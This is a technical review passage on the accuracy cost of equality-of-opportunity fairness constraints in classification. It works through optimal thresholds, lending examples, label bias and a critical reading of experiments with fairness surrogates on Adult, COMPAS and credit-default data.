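Both thresholds equal one half when λ is zero. As λ rises, the threshold rises in A and falls in B. It moves further in the group with fewer qualified people, because each approval there changes the rate more. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives these thresholds for any permitted gap. The bank should use the smallest λ that brings the gap within its tolerance.

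Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already shown that the best constrained rule uses group-specific thresholds, but they gave no formula for them. They studied decisions about detaining defendants before trial, and required that people who would not commit a violent crime be detained at equal rates across groups. Since those people deserve release, this is equality of opportunity with the labels swapped. They also raised a serious objection: group-specific thresholds, unlike a single threshold, hold people to different standards.

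### An example with 200 applicants

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, who fall into three cells:

| | High η | Middle η | Low η | Expected repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 people at 0.9 | 20 people at 0.6 | 40 people at 0.1 | 52 |
| Group B | 20 people at 0.9 | 20 people at 0.4 | 60 people at 0.1 | 32 |

The best unconstrained rule approves both high cells and A's middle cell. It is correct for 84 people in each group, but approves 48 of the 52 repayers in A and only 18 of the 32 in B. The table compares it with some alternatives.

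| Rule | Accuracy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained rule | 84% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Also approve B's middle cell | 82% | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Refuse A's middle cell instead | 82% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Approve B's middle cell and refuse 48% of A's at random | 81.0% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 58% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving B's middle cell replaces 12 correct refusals with 8 correct approvals, so the bank loses four correct decisions out of 200. Refusing A's middle cell loses the same number but closes slightly less of the gap, so B's cell should change first. The formula gives the same order. With p_A = 0.26 and p_B = 0.16, B's threshold falls to 0.4 at λ = 0.08, while A's rises to 0.6 only at λ = 0.087. Each of these values of λ is also the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. For example, approving B's middle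 cell closes the gap by 0.25 and lowers accuracy by 0.02, which is 0.08 per unit. At λ = 0.08 the threshold is 0.4 in B and 0.59 in A, so an applicant with an even chance of repaying would get a loan in B but not in A.

The changes that add the least error for a given reduction in the gap come first, so each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the one before. Zeng and colleagues prove that the curve of lowest error against permitted gap always has this convex shape.

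In the proof, the bank may randomise, which matters when many applicants share the same η. If the bank must treat everyone in a cell alike, it can get a gap of exactly zero in this example only by approving everybody or nobody. With randomisation, it loses three points of accuracy instead of 26 to reach a zero gap. When η varies continuously across applicants, the bank can fine-tune the thresholds and doesn't need to randomise.

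Randomisation also changes the earlier comparison of models P, Q and R, in which no penalty weight selected Q. If P's gap favours group A, a bank that used P for half of its applicants, chosen at random, and R for the rest would have an error rate of 0.165 and a gap of 0.06. Both are lower than Q's 0.17 and 0.07.

### When the classifier cannot see the group

A group-blind classifier has to give everyone with the same features the same decision. Let η now be the probability of repayment given the features alone, and let a be the probability that a *qualified* applicant with those features belongs to group A. The best rule becomes

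approve if η > 1/(2 − λ[a/p_A − (1 − a)/p_B]).

If the features determine the group, a is 1 or 0 and the formula reduces to the two thresholds above. If they carry no information about a qualified applicant's group, a is p_A/(p_A + p_B) for everyone, the bracket is zero and the threshold stays at one half. The constraint raises the threshold for applicants whose features are typical of qualified people in A and lowers it for those typical of B. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive an equivalent rule, as do Zeng and colleagues.

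Equal opportunity can require a much larger loss of accuracy when the classifier is group-blind. Suppose that, in the example, people in corresponding cells of the two groups have identical features. The bank then sees 40 middle applicants, of whom 20 would repay, so it loses no accuracy by approving them all. Before it imposes any constraint, its accuracy is 82% and its gap is 0.11. To close the remaining gap, the bank would have to refuse about 85% of the applicants in the *high* cell at random, which would reduce its accuracy to 61.6%. A bank that knew the groups could close the same gap by losing one more percentage point of accuracy. The blind bank loses so much more because refusing high-cell applicants lowers the true positive rate in both groups, by almost as much in B as in A.

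*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), extends the group-blind result to any number of classes and groups. The best rule adjusts the probability of each class according to the person's likely group, then predicts the class with the highest adjusted value. Their version of equal opportunity requires each class to be predicted correctly at the same rate in every group. With two classes, this is equalized odds, which can reduce accuracy more than equalizing true positive rates alone.

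To make the problem easier to solve, the paper also adds a reward for randomised decisions. With two classes, the best classifier then approves each person with a probability given by a sigmoid of their adjusted score. If a bank randomised this way, the sigmoid surrogate would exactly equal the expected gap. The error arises because banks turn the sigmoid's output into a yes/no decision.

### When the cost is zero

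Equality of opportunity costs nothing if the features predict repayment perfectly, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it.

Equal opportunity also loses no accuracy when the most accurate unconstrained rule already has equal true positive rates, which can happen even if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose group A has 50 people at η = 0.8 and 50 at 0.2, while group B has 25 at 0.8 and 75 at about 0.067. Half of A and a quarter of B would repay. The bank is most accurate when it approves only the people at 0.8. It then approves 40 of the 50 people who would repay in A and 20 of the 25 in B, so both true positive rates are 0.8. Demographic parity would reduce accuracy here, because the bank approves 50% of A and 25% of B.

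How much accuracy the constraint loses depends on whose decisions have to change. Each changed decision loses |2η − 1| correct decisions on average, so changing decisions for people whose η is near one half loses little accuracy. Menon and Williamson describe this in terms of alignment. Fairness tends to reduce accuracy more when the features that predict the label also predict the group.

A bank whose model is not yet the best possible can improve accuracy and fairness together. If the bank in the example learned exactly who in the two middle cells would repay, its accuracy without any constraint would rise from 84% to 92%, and the gap would fall from 0.36 to 0.11.

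Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found this pattern in US property taxes, where crude valuations overtax the owners of cheaper homes. When they added property characteristics to simulated valuation models, accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They measured fairness by whether taxes are proportional to home values, not by true positive rates, but the same reasoning applies to both measures. The theoretical loss of accuracy applies only to a model that already makes the best use of the available information.

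### When the labels themselves are biased

All these calculations treat the recorded labels as correct. If many qualified people in group B have the unfavourable label because a prejudiced manager rated them or because the police arrest them more readily, a model that accepts them will appear less accurate than one that refuses them. Measured accuracy may then fall under a fairness constraint because the model no longer reproduces the errors in the data.

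Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equality of opportunity can undo such bias completely. They assume that the best rule for the true labels, h*, approves the same share of both groups. The true label disagrees with h* at random with probability e, which is below one half and the same for everyone. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and bias affects its training data in two ways:

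- Records of qualified people stay in the data with probability β₊, and records of unqualified people with probability β₋.
- Each remaining qualified person gets the unfavourable label with probability ν.

The theorem then requires two inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − eβ₋] > 0,

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₋ − e(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

Under the first condition, most of the people h* approves, across both groups together, have favourable recorded labels, and under the second, most of those it refuses have unfavourable ones. If both hold, h* is the most accurate classifier on the biased data among those with equal true positive rates on that data, so the bank can look for h* without knowing how large the bias is.

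The proof works because the bias removes favourable labels from qualified people in B at random, regardless of their features. Those who keep a favourable label are a random sample of all qualified people in B, so a classifier's true positive rate is the same on the biased data as on the true labels. The gap in true positive rates between A and B is therefore measured correctly, even though accuracy is not. The constraint also prevents the bank from refusing everyone in B, because it would then have to refuse everyone in A too, which would be a mistake according to A's labels.

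For example, suppose B is a quarter of the population, h* approves half of each group, and e is 0.1. No records are missing, but 60% of the qualified people in B have the wrong label. Of the people in B whom h* would approve, 90% are qualified but only 36% have a favourable label, so a classifier trained without the constraint rejects everyone in B.

| Training | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
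|---|---|---|
| Without a constraint | 87.5% | 80% |
| With equality of opportunity | 84% | 90% |

A researcher who tested both models on the recorded labels would report that the constraint lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, when it had in fact raised it by 10.

The two inequalities hold for any amount of this kind of bias if B is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, or if B is at most a quarter and e is below 1/3. They can fail outside these ranges. For example, if B were three quarters of the population and e were 0.3, with 60% of qualified people in B still mislabelled, only 38.5% of the people whom h* approves would have favourable labels, so the best fair classifier on the biased data would refuse everyone. If the second inequality fails instead, the best fair classifier on that data approves everyone.

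The other assumptions matter as much. If the best rule for the true labels itself has a gap, as in the example with 200 applicants, an exact constraint rules it out. The same happens if mislabelling depends on the features. Suppose h* approves 90 of 100 qualified people in B, and prejudiced raters mislabel 60 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The true positive rate of h* in B then appears to be 30/40 = 0.75 instead of 0.9, so h* no longer looks fair. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an exact solution of the constrained problem, so it does not show that training with a surrogate would find h*.

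Other remedies work in fewer cases in this model. Equalized odds can recover h* when qualified people are missing from the data but not when they are mislabelled, because mislabelled people whom h* approves count as false positives. Demographic parity fails in both cases. Reweighting the data works against either problem alone but can fail when both occur.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when e is the same for everyone. The inequalities remain sufficient when the error probability varies from person to person, provided that it never exceeds e and both groups still have equal shares of qualified people. They also extend the result to arbitrary data and restricted types of classifier, provided that the best classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.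 These extensions make the theorem less dependent on a stylised dataset, but they keep its central requirement that the right answer already satisfies equality of opportunity.

The recorded data cannot show whether that requirement holds. The labels in the mislabelling example would look the same if they were all correct and people in B repaid less often. In that case, the constraint would truly lower accuracy by 3.5 points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about how the labels arose. Blum and Stangl point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. This is relevant to COMPAS, whose labels record rearrest rather than reoffending.

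### Three losses inside one accuracy figure

Even with correct labels, the accuracy cost in an experiment mixes three losses:

- The *unavoidable cost* is the difference in accuracy between the best unconstrained model and the best model whose true gap is within the tolerance.
- The *loss from surrogate error* is the further accuracy lost because training limits the surrogate gap and not the true one.
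- The *loss from failed optimisation* is the difference between the best model for the surrogate problem and the model that training actually finds.

The ordinary model in the comparison is not perfect either, and its shortfall makes the measured cost smaller:

measured cost = unavoidable cost + loss from surrogate error + loss from failed optimisation − shortfall of the ordinary model.

Suppose the bank with 200 applicants tolerates a gap of 0.15 and does not randomise. Its best possible accuracy is 82%, so the unavoidable drop in accuracy is 2 points. If the surrogate overstates the gap, the best solution under it might approve B's middle cell and refuse A's. That gives an accuracy of 80% and a gap of −0.12, which loses 2 more points. If training then stops at a model with 79% accuracy, failed optimisation loses another point. Compared with an ordinary model at 83.5%, the measured drop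 would be 4.5 points, of which equality of opportunity requires only 2. The measured drop can even be negative if the ordinary model is poor enough.

If the surrogate instead understates the gap, training can stop too early, producing a model that is more accurate but exceeds the allowed gap. Comparisons should therefore use models with the same *true* gap.

One can estimate the unavoidable loss of accuracy by training a flexible model to predict η and applying the optimal thresholds, or their group-blind version for a group-blind classifier. Changing λ then requires no retraining. The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. For a simpler type of model, such as logistic regression, the unavoidable loss may be larger, because there may be no model of that type that matches the best fair rule.

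The training procedure affects how much accuracy is lost to failed optimisation. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2021) rescale and weight the two objectives, then minimise the larger one instead of their sum. In principle, this can find every model on the Pareto front, including ones like Q that a weighted sum misses, in about the same computing time.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, calculate a different kind of fairness cost. Boosting combines many simple rules, each trained on data that gives more weight to the people whom earlier rules got wrong. The authors adjust these weights so that qualified people in the two groups have nearly equal total weight. A rule's *edge* is one half minus its error rate. The adjustment can reduce the edge on the original weights by at most

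δ = √(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adjusted weights are from the original ones. After T rounds, the error rate on the training data is at most exp(−2 Σ(γ − δ)²), where γ is each rule's edge on the adjusted weights and the sum runs over the rounds.

If γ is 0.10 and KL is 0.0032, then δ is 0.04 and the guaranteed edge is 0.06. Reaching the same error bound then takes about 2.8 times as many rounds, which is (0.10/0.06)². This slows training, which is different from the unavoidable loss of accuracy. If the guaranteed edge stays above a fixed positive level, the training error eventually reaches zero, and so does the gap on the training data. Asiaee and Aryan also stress that their constraint applies to the training weights and does not guarantee that the finished classifier is fair.

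## Experiments with the tanh surrogate on Adult, COMPAS and credit default

Padh and colleagues were the first to measure how much the tanh surrogate reduces accuracy. They used Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, the 2001 Dutch census and CelebA. The census dataset covers 60,420 people, and the task is to predict whether someone has a high-income occupation. For CelebA, their model uses yes/no descriptions of the photographs, rather than the images themselves, to predict whether a celebrity is smiling.

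On every dataset except COMPAS, they trained on 10,000 records, used another 5,000 to choose a model and tested it on the rest. COMPAS is smaller, so they used 3,000 records for training and 2,000 for choosing a model, which left about 1,200 for testing. The network has two hidden layers of 60 and 25 units. They chose c = 3 after trial runs but reported no results for other values. Each run of MAMO-fair produces a front of models, and they kept the one closest to the ideal point. This rule, called LINMAP, is meant to favour neither objective.

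Each cell gives the equal-opportunity gap, then the error rate (one minus accuracy):

| Model | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.23, 0.32 | 0.08, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.15 |
| MAMO-fair | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.15 |
| MAMO-fair, also trained for demographic parity | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.11, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.19 | 0.01, 0.16 |
| SearchFair | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.45 | 0.01, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.17 |
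| Linear surrogate (Zafar and colleagues) | 0.09, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.15 |
| Lagrangian method (Cotter and colleagues) | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.45 | 0.00, 0.19 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Constant classifier | 0, 0.24 | 0, 0.46 | 0, 0.48 | 0, 0.48 |

MAMO-fair removed between 60% and 75% of the gap on each dataset. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on Adult and COMPAS, and the error did not visibly rise on the other two datasets. The constant classifier would have lowered accuracy by 7 points on Adult and 14 on COMPAS. The demographic-parity gap similarly fell from 0.19 to 0.09 on Adult and from 0.20 to 0.04 on COMPAS, and accuracy again dropped by at most one point.

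The increases in error are so small that rounding matters. An error reported as rising from 0.17 to 0.18 may have risen by anywhere between almost zero and almost two percentage points, and an error that stays at 0.18 may have risen by nearly one point.

The gap also varied between runs, by about 0.03 on Adult. The Adult test set contains roughly 1,250 high-earning women, so random sampling of the test records would produce a standard error of only about 0.015. Most of the variation must therefore come from real differences between the trained models, and a bank that trained only once might get a gap of 0.02 or 0.08. The COMPAS test set has about 640 people with the favourable label. Even with two groups of equal size and true positive rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.04, which is as large as the variation that Padh and colleagues report.

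### Did the other methods lose more accuracy?

Padh and colleagues conclude that MAMO-fair always loses the least accuracy. The best support comes from Adult, where SearchFair reached the same gap of 0.05 as MAMO-fair but with an error two points higher. On the Dutch census, however, the printed figures show that the older methods, SearchFair and the linear surrogate, had the same error as MAMO-fair and a smaller gap.

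A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Padh and colleagues copied the figures for the competing methods from the earlier paper by Lohaus and colleagues, whose models were not neural networks. They matched its features, sample sizes and number of runs, but a two-layer network may still predict better than a simpler model, whatever the fairness method. They also don't make clear whether the unconstrained row describes their own network or the earlier paper's model. If it is the earlier model, the one-point loss in accuracy reflects both the fairness term and the change of model.

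The methods also stop at different gaps, most obviously on COMPAS, where SearchFair has a gap of 0.01 and an error of 0.45 while MAMO-fair has 0.08 and 0.33. Neither dominates the other. A lottery provides a common benchmark. Suppose a court uses the unconstrained model for a random share of defendants and the constant classifier for the rest. With the unconstrained model's gap G and error e, and the constant classifier's error k, the lottery reaches a gap of g with an error of

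k − (g/G)(k − e).

On Adult, for example, the lottery reaches a gap of 0.05 by using the unconstrained model for 28% of people, which gives an error of 0.24 − 0.28 × 0.07 = 0.22. The lottery needs no fairness training, so a useful method should clearly beat it.

| Method | Adult: error | Adult: lottery with the same gap | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: lottery with the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMO-fair | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
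| SearchFair | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

MAMO-fair beats the lottery on both datasets, by 8 points on COMPAS, where none of its rivals beats it. A method that only matches a lottery has probably missed better models, so the rivals' error of 0.45 is weak evidence of how much accuracy must be lost to reach a gap of 0.01. MAMO-fair never reached a gap that small on COMPAS. Mixing its model with the constant classifier until the gap is 0.01 would give an error of 0.44, almost the same as SearchFair's. The experiment shows that the tanh surrogate can remove much of the gap on COMPAS with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can remove nearly all of it with so little loss.

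### A later study in which some runs collapsed

In 2025 Mondal and colleagues reran MAMO-fair as a baseline for their own method, APFEx. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and repeated every experiment ten times. They describe their version of the surrogate as the two-sided tanh, a sharp sigmoid. They number the sensitive attributes in their results instead of naming them, but their data descriptions list sex first for Adult and CelebA and race first for COMPAS. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

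| | Ordinary network | MAMO-fair, first attribute | MAMO-fair, second attribute | APFEx, first attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: accuracy | 83.3% | 82.6% ± 2.3 | 66.9% ± 23.1 | 76.1% ± 0.1 |
| Adult: gap | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 65.1% | 66.9% ± 2.5 | 67.3% ± 1.5 | 58.0% ± 5.4 |
| COMPAS: gap | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| CelebA: accuracy | 85.9% | 71.1% ± 17.3 | 64.0% ± 17.9 | 58.6% ± 13.5 |
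| CelebA: gap | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

For the first attribute on Adult, MAMO-fair was 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network, which agrees with the original experiment. On COMPAS it was nearly two points more accurate, but a weak baseline probably explains this apparent gain. The ordinary network reached only 65.1%, compared with 68% for the unconstrained model in the original experiment. The gap on COMPAS also stayed larger than in the original experiment, at 0.14 instead of 0.08.

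For the second attribute on Adult, presumably race, average accuracy fell to 66.9% and varied by 23 points between runs. This average is well below the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Two or three collapsed runs out of ten would explain both numbers, since a collapsed network that predicts a high income for everyone is right only about a quarter of the time, while the other runs could still be close to 80%. A collapsed network also has a gap of zero, so every collapse makes the average gap look better. CelebA shows the same pattern for both attributes. About four collapsed runs would explain the 71.1% accuracy there, whereas the original experiment found no visible loss of accuracy.

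These collapses are consistent with MAMO-fair's weak safeguard, which adds cross-entropy to the fairness objective with a weight of only 0.1. A developer can easily spot a collapsed model and retrain it. An average over ten runs does not distinguish a method that always loses 16 points of accuracy from one that loses one point when it works and fails a quarter of the time.

APFEx has very probably become a constant classifier on Adult, where Mondal and colleagues describe its zero gap as perfect fairness. Its accuracy of 76.1% is what a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everyone in the full, uncleaned dataset. Its equal-opportunity and demographic-parity gaps are both zero to four decimal places in every run, whereas a model that distinguished between people would almost certainly show some difference between the groups. On German Credit, about 70% of the 1,000 loan applicants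 have the favourable label, and APFEx reaches exactly 70.5% accuracy in every run for the second attribute, again with no gap.

Other entries should be read with caution. The ordinary network's gap on Adult, 0.47, is much larger than the 0.18 in the original experiment. Mondal and colleagues use 0.47 both for single attributes and for combined groups such as Black women, although the two measures would normally differ. The 0.47 and the 0.03 it was reduced to may therefore measure different quantities. On four of the five datasets, they also report the same results for SearchFair on the second attribute as for an unrelated method, matching to four decimal places and in the standard deviation. One version of MAMO-fair has an accuracy of 11.4% on German Credit, so reversing all its decisions would give an accuracy of 88.6%.

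The small datasets add little evidence. On German Credit, MAMO-fair raised the gap for the first attribute from 0.07 to 0.12. On a heart-disease dataset with 303 patients, it raised the gap from 0.23 to 0.27 and cut accuracy from 82% to 73%. The test sets contain 150 and about 45 people respectively, too few to measure changes of this size in the gap.

### Hypervolumes that hide the accuracy cost

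Ruchte and Grabocka extended the use of the tanh surrogate to credit-default data with COSMOS, their single network for all preferences. They used sex as the sensitive attribute, the same hidden-layer sizes as Padh and colleagues, and c = 1. They compared COSMOS with ParetoMTL and with two *hypernetworks*, large networks that produce the weights of a smaller network for each preference. On Adult, the hypernetworks have 716,000 parameters, compared with 7,000 for COSMOS.

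The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five runs. The last row is a calculation for a constant classifier that predicts the average probability for everyone and has a surrogate gap of zero.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 3.34 | 3.72 | 3.12 |
| Hypernetwork with a weighted sum | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.12 |
| Hypernetwork with preference-guided steps | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.11 |
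| ParetoMTL | 2.90 | 2.15 | 3.10 |
| Single-task training | 3.36 | 3.81 | 3.12 |
| Constant classifier | 2.90 | 2.62 | 2.94 |

COSMOS and the hypernetworks perform almost equally well, so COSMOS's much smaller network doesn't appear to hurt performance. ParetoMTL is no better than the constant classifier on Adult and worse than it on COMPAS.

These numbers don't show how much accuracy is lost by reducing the gap. A hypervolume combines both objectives into one area, so a slightly lower cross-entropy can offset a slightly larger gap. With the reference point of (2, 2), a model with a cross-entropy of 0.33 and no surrogate gap scores 3.34, as does a model with a cross-entropy of 0.32 and a surrogate gap of 0.012. Both objectives are also training losses. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the model is, so it can change even when every decision stays the same. The surrogate with c = 1 gives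 little weight to narrow approvals, and the printed formula divides by the size of the whole sample. Calculating the lost accuracy would require the error and true gap of the individual models, and Ruchte and Grabocka report neither for these datasets.

The COMPAS hypervolume of 3.72 also looks too good. Ruchte and Grabocka define their losses as positive, so a hypervolume can be at most 2 × (2 − the lowest cross-entropy), and 3.72 requires a cross-entropy of 0.14 or less. Cross-entropy is an average over defendants, and each wrong decision adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the sum, so the model could be wrong for at most 20% of them. In the other experiments with the tanh surrogate, the error on COMPAS is never below 32%. One of the input features may reveal the outcome, or the surrogate, which has no absolute value in the printed formula, may have gone far below zero and inflated the hypervolume.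 In either case, the result does not reflect performance on the usual COMPAS prediction problem.

### The credit-default data have little gap to close

On the Default data, all the trained methods score between 3.10 and 3.12, which suggests that accuracy and fairness between the sexes hardly conflict. An ordinary network with a cross-entropy of 0.44 and a surrogate gap of 0.005 would score 3.11 without any fairness training, so a method can tie for the best score just by predicting default well.

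Ruchte and Grabocka do not report the unconstrained gap, but the class shares allow a rough estimate. In this dataset, 22.1% of customers default, and about 60% of customers are women. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 82% of customers correctly and wrongly marks 5% of those who would pay as defaulters. It must then catch about 36% of the real defaulters. Men default 1.16 times as often as women. If paying men are also 1.16 times as likely as paying women to be marked as defaulters, the rates are 5.5% for men and 4.7% for women, and the equal-opportunity gap is about 0.008. If the ratio is 1.35, the gap is about 0.015. At the extreme, if every wrongly marked customer were a man, the gap would be 0.13.

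The likely gap of one or two percentage points is hard to detect. Ruchte and Grabocka test on 20% of the data, or 6,000 customers. With true positive rates near 95%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 percentage points, so an ordinary model might appear fair in one test sample and slightly unfair in the next. The estimated gap also depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Among defaulters, whom the original data code as 1, it would be about 5.5 percentage points under the same assumption about men and women.

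The Default data are therefore a poor test of how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying equality of opportunity. Among people who pay, the ordinary model already treats men and women almost equally, so a negligible loss of accuracy would mainly reflect this small initial gap and would not show that the tanh surrogate can close a large one with little loss.

### Recent training methods on the same data

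In 2026, Celik and colleagues used the same three datasets to test MOSEL, the method that splits a network in two. They train on cross-entropy and the tanh surrogate of Padh and colleagues, with sex as the sensitive attribute, but evaluate by test error and the true gap. This removes the main problem with the COSMOS hypervolumes. However, they still give errors and gaps only as points in plots. Their numerical results compare whole fronts, so they do not show how much accuracy any one model loses.

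Hypervolume is scaled so that a perfect front would score 1. For the weighted-sum version of MOSEL, the table compares the hypervolume on the two training losses with the hypervolume on test error and the true gap.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the training losses | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Score on test error and true gap | 0.849 | 0.568 | 0.922 |
| Models that no other dominates, out of 25 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 15.4 |

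On COMPAS, a front that looks nearly ideal in the training losses scores much lower on actual decisions. The drop does not measure surrogate error exactly, because losses and errors are scaled by different worst values. But COSMOS drops just as far, from 0.928 to 0.567, so a high surrogate score is evidently a poor guide to real performance on this dataset.

The problem may also lie in the COMPAS data. The networks of Celik and colleagues have 2,811 parameters on COMPAS, exactly as many as a network of this shape would have with 20 input features. Ruchte and Grabocka also have 20 features after cleaning the data, and the parameter counts match on Adult and Default too. The two studies probably use the same prepared data, so if a feature reveals the outcome in one, it would also do so in the other.

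The scores on Default are high for every method, partly because of how Celik and colleagues set the scale. They place the worst point 0.05 beyond the largest error and the largest gap any method reached. If errors on Default range from 18% to the constant classifier's 22.1%, a constant classifier alone scores 0.05/0.091, or about 0.55. Setting separate thresholds for each group after ordinary training scored 0.925, about the same as MOSEL's 0.922, as expected when there is little gap to close.

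Celik and colleagues also tried a version of MOSEL that can reach the parts of a front a weighted sum misses. It scored lower on Adult (0.776) and Default (0.897), and about the same on COMPAS (0.560). On these datasets, the theoretical weakness of weighted sums seems to matter less than how well training works.

In a second study from 2026, Hu and colleagues trained models on Adult to test rules for combining gradients. The results were less encouraging. All the models still had gaps above 0.5, and the most accurate reached only 79.0%. The network was larger, with three hidden layers of 256 units, and training included a third objective, a tanh surrogate for the gap in false positive rates. DualProj gave the highest accuracy, and the shortest-vector rule, which MAMO-fair also uses, gave the lowest.

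These models do worse than an ordinary network did in the earlier experiments. The unconstrained model of Padh and colleagues had an accuracy of 83% and a gap of 0.18, and even the ordinary network of Mondal and colleagues, with its suspiciously large gap of 0.47, dominates every model that Hu and colleagues report. Part of this may be explained by differences in data preparation, incomplete training or an error in the surrogate, such as passing it a probability without first subtracting the threshold. Hu and colleagues include no unconstrained network, so their results cannot show whether training with the tanh surrogate narrowed or widened the gap.

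## How surrogates compare with one another and with threshold adjustment

Most experiments on surrogates other than tanh test demographic parity, not equality of opportunity. They help compare the surrogates, but their accuracy losses do not apply to equality of opportunity, because demographic parity can rule out even a perfect classifier. In the Adult training data of Khatti and colleagues, where 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a perfect classifier would have a demographic-parity gap of 0.20.

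### Surrogates in logistic regression

Yao and colleagues compared five surrogates on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. The last is a dataset of 41,188 clients, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit and the groups are clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. They used a linear classifier throughout, trained it on 70% of the records, chose settings on 5% and tested on the remaining 25%. They measured only demographic parity. Each cell gives accuracy, then the absolute gap:

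| Surrogate | Adult | COMPAS | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8%, 0.182 | 66.6%, 0.281 | 91.0%, 0.192 |
| Linear | 81.0%, 0.060 | 63.6%, 0.039 | 89.2%, 0.037 |
| Log-sigmoid | 80.8%, 0.052 | 62.9%, 0.039 | 89.4%, 0.043 |
| Hinge | 80.8%, 0.051 | 62.5%, 0.033 | 89.1%, 0.035 |
| Sigmoid | 80.2%, 0.033 | 62.9%, 0.034 | 88.9%, 0.021 |
| General sigmoid | 80.5%, 0.029 | 62.7%, 0.030 | 88.9%, 0.014 |

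On all three datasets, the general sigmoid has the smallest gap but is less accurate than the linear surrogate. The case for it is strongest on Adult, where it halves the linear surrogate's gap and loses only another half a point of accuracy. Its gap also varies less there, with a standard deviation of 0.010, compared with 0.020 for the linear surrogate and 0.025 for the hinge and log-sigmoid. Random sampling of the test records alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.007.

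The COMPAS results are too noisy to rank the surrogates. The five surrogates' gaps range only from 0.030 to 0.039, but the test set has about 1,320 defendants, so the measured gap has a standard error of nearly 0.03. Even a perfectly fair model would show an average absolute gap of about 0.02.

The surrogates' small gaps on Bank Marketing are not much of an achievement. Only about 11% of the clients open a deposit, so a classifier that always predicts no deposit is right 88.7% of the time. Choosing at random between that classifier and the unconstrained model would match every surrogate's accuracy at the same gap to within 0.2 percentage points. On Adult, the general sigmoid beats this random mixture by about four points and the linear surrogate by three.

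The general sigmoid also had an advantage in tuning, because Yao and colleagues chose its sharpness from five values according to fairness on the validation data, and the other surrogates have no such setting. They also compared the general sigmoid with two methods that use no fairness surrogate, the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues and an adaptive reweighting scheme. It gave fairer models than both on COMPAS and Bank Marketing, but on Adult they report an advantage only over the reweighting scheme.

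Bendekgey and Sudderth compared surrogates over a range of penalty weights, which gives a curve of accuracy against the gap for each one. They used logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS and tested both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which they define over people with label 0. On COMPAS, label 0 means the defendant did not reoffend, so this matches the definition used here. On Adult it means a low income, so their Adult experiment equalises *false* positive rates. Their own surrogates did about as well as earlier ones on these small datasets. But the ReLU surrogate for equality of opportunity broke down on COMPAS once the penalty weight passed the critical value their theory predicts.

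A synthetic example from the same work shows that a single outlier can sharply reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained with the linear surrogate. Without a constraint, the classifier was 89% accurate and had a demographic-parity gap of 0.33. The linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid upper bound each reduced the gap to 0.03, with an accuracy of 74%. Bendekgey and Sudderth then added one person far from everyone else, whom the unconstrained model already classified correctly. The log-sigmoid model did not change, but the linear model's accuracy fell to 53% because the new person's very large score dominated their group's average.

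### Deep networks

The choice of surrogate matters more in deep networks. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained image classifiers to detect smiles in two sets of photographs, CelebA and Faces of the World. They also trained a language model, BERT, to predict from the text of a Yelp review whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. Only the CelebA experiments included equality of opportunity, again among people with label 0, who here are not smiling.

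On CelebA, the linear surrogate produced average log-likelihoods about a thousand times worse than its competitors'. It did less damage on the other two datasets, where training started from networks that already had useful features. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that this starting point kept the networks from learning a feature that lowers the surrogate's value but doesn't help prediction.

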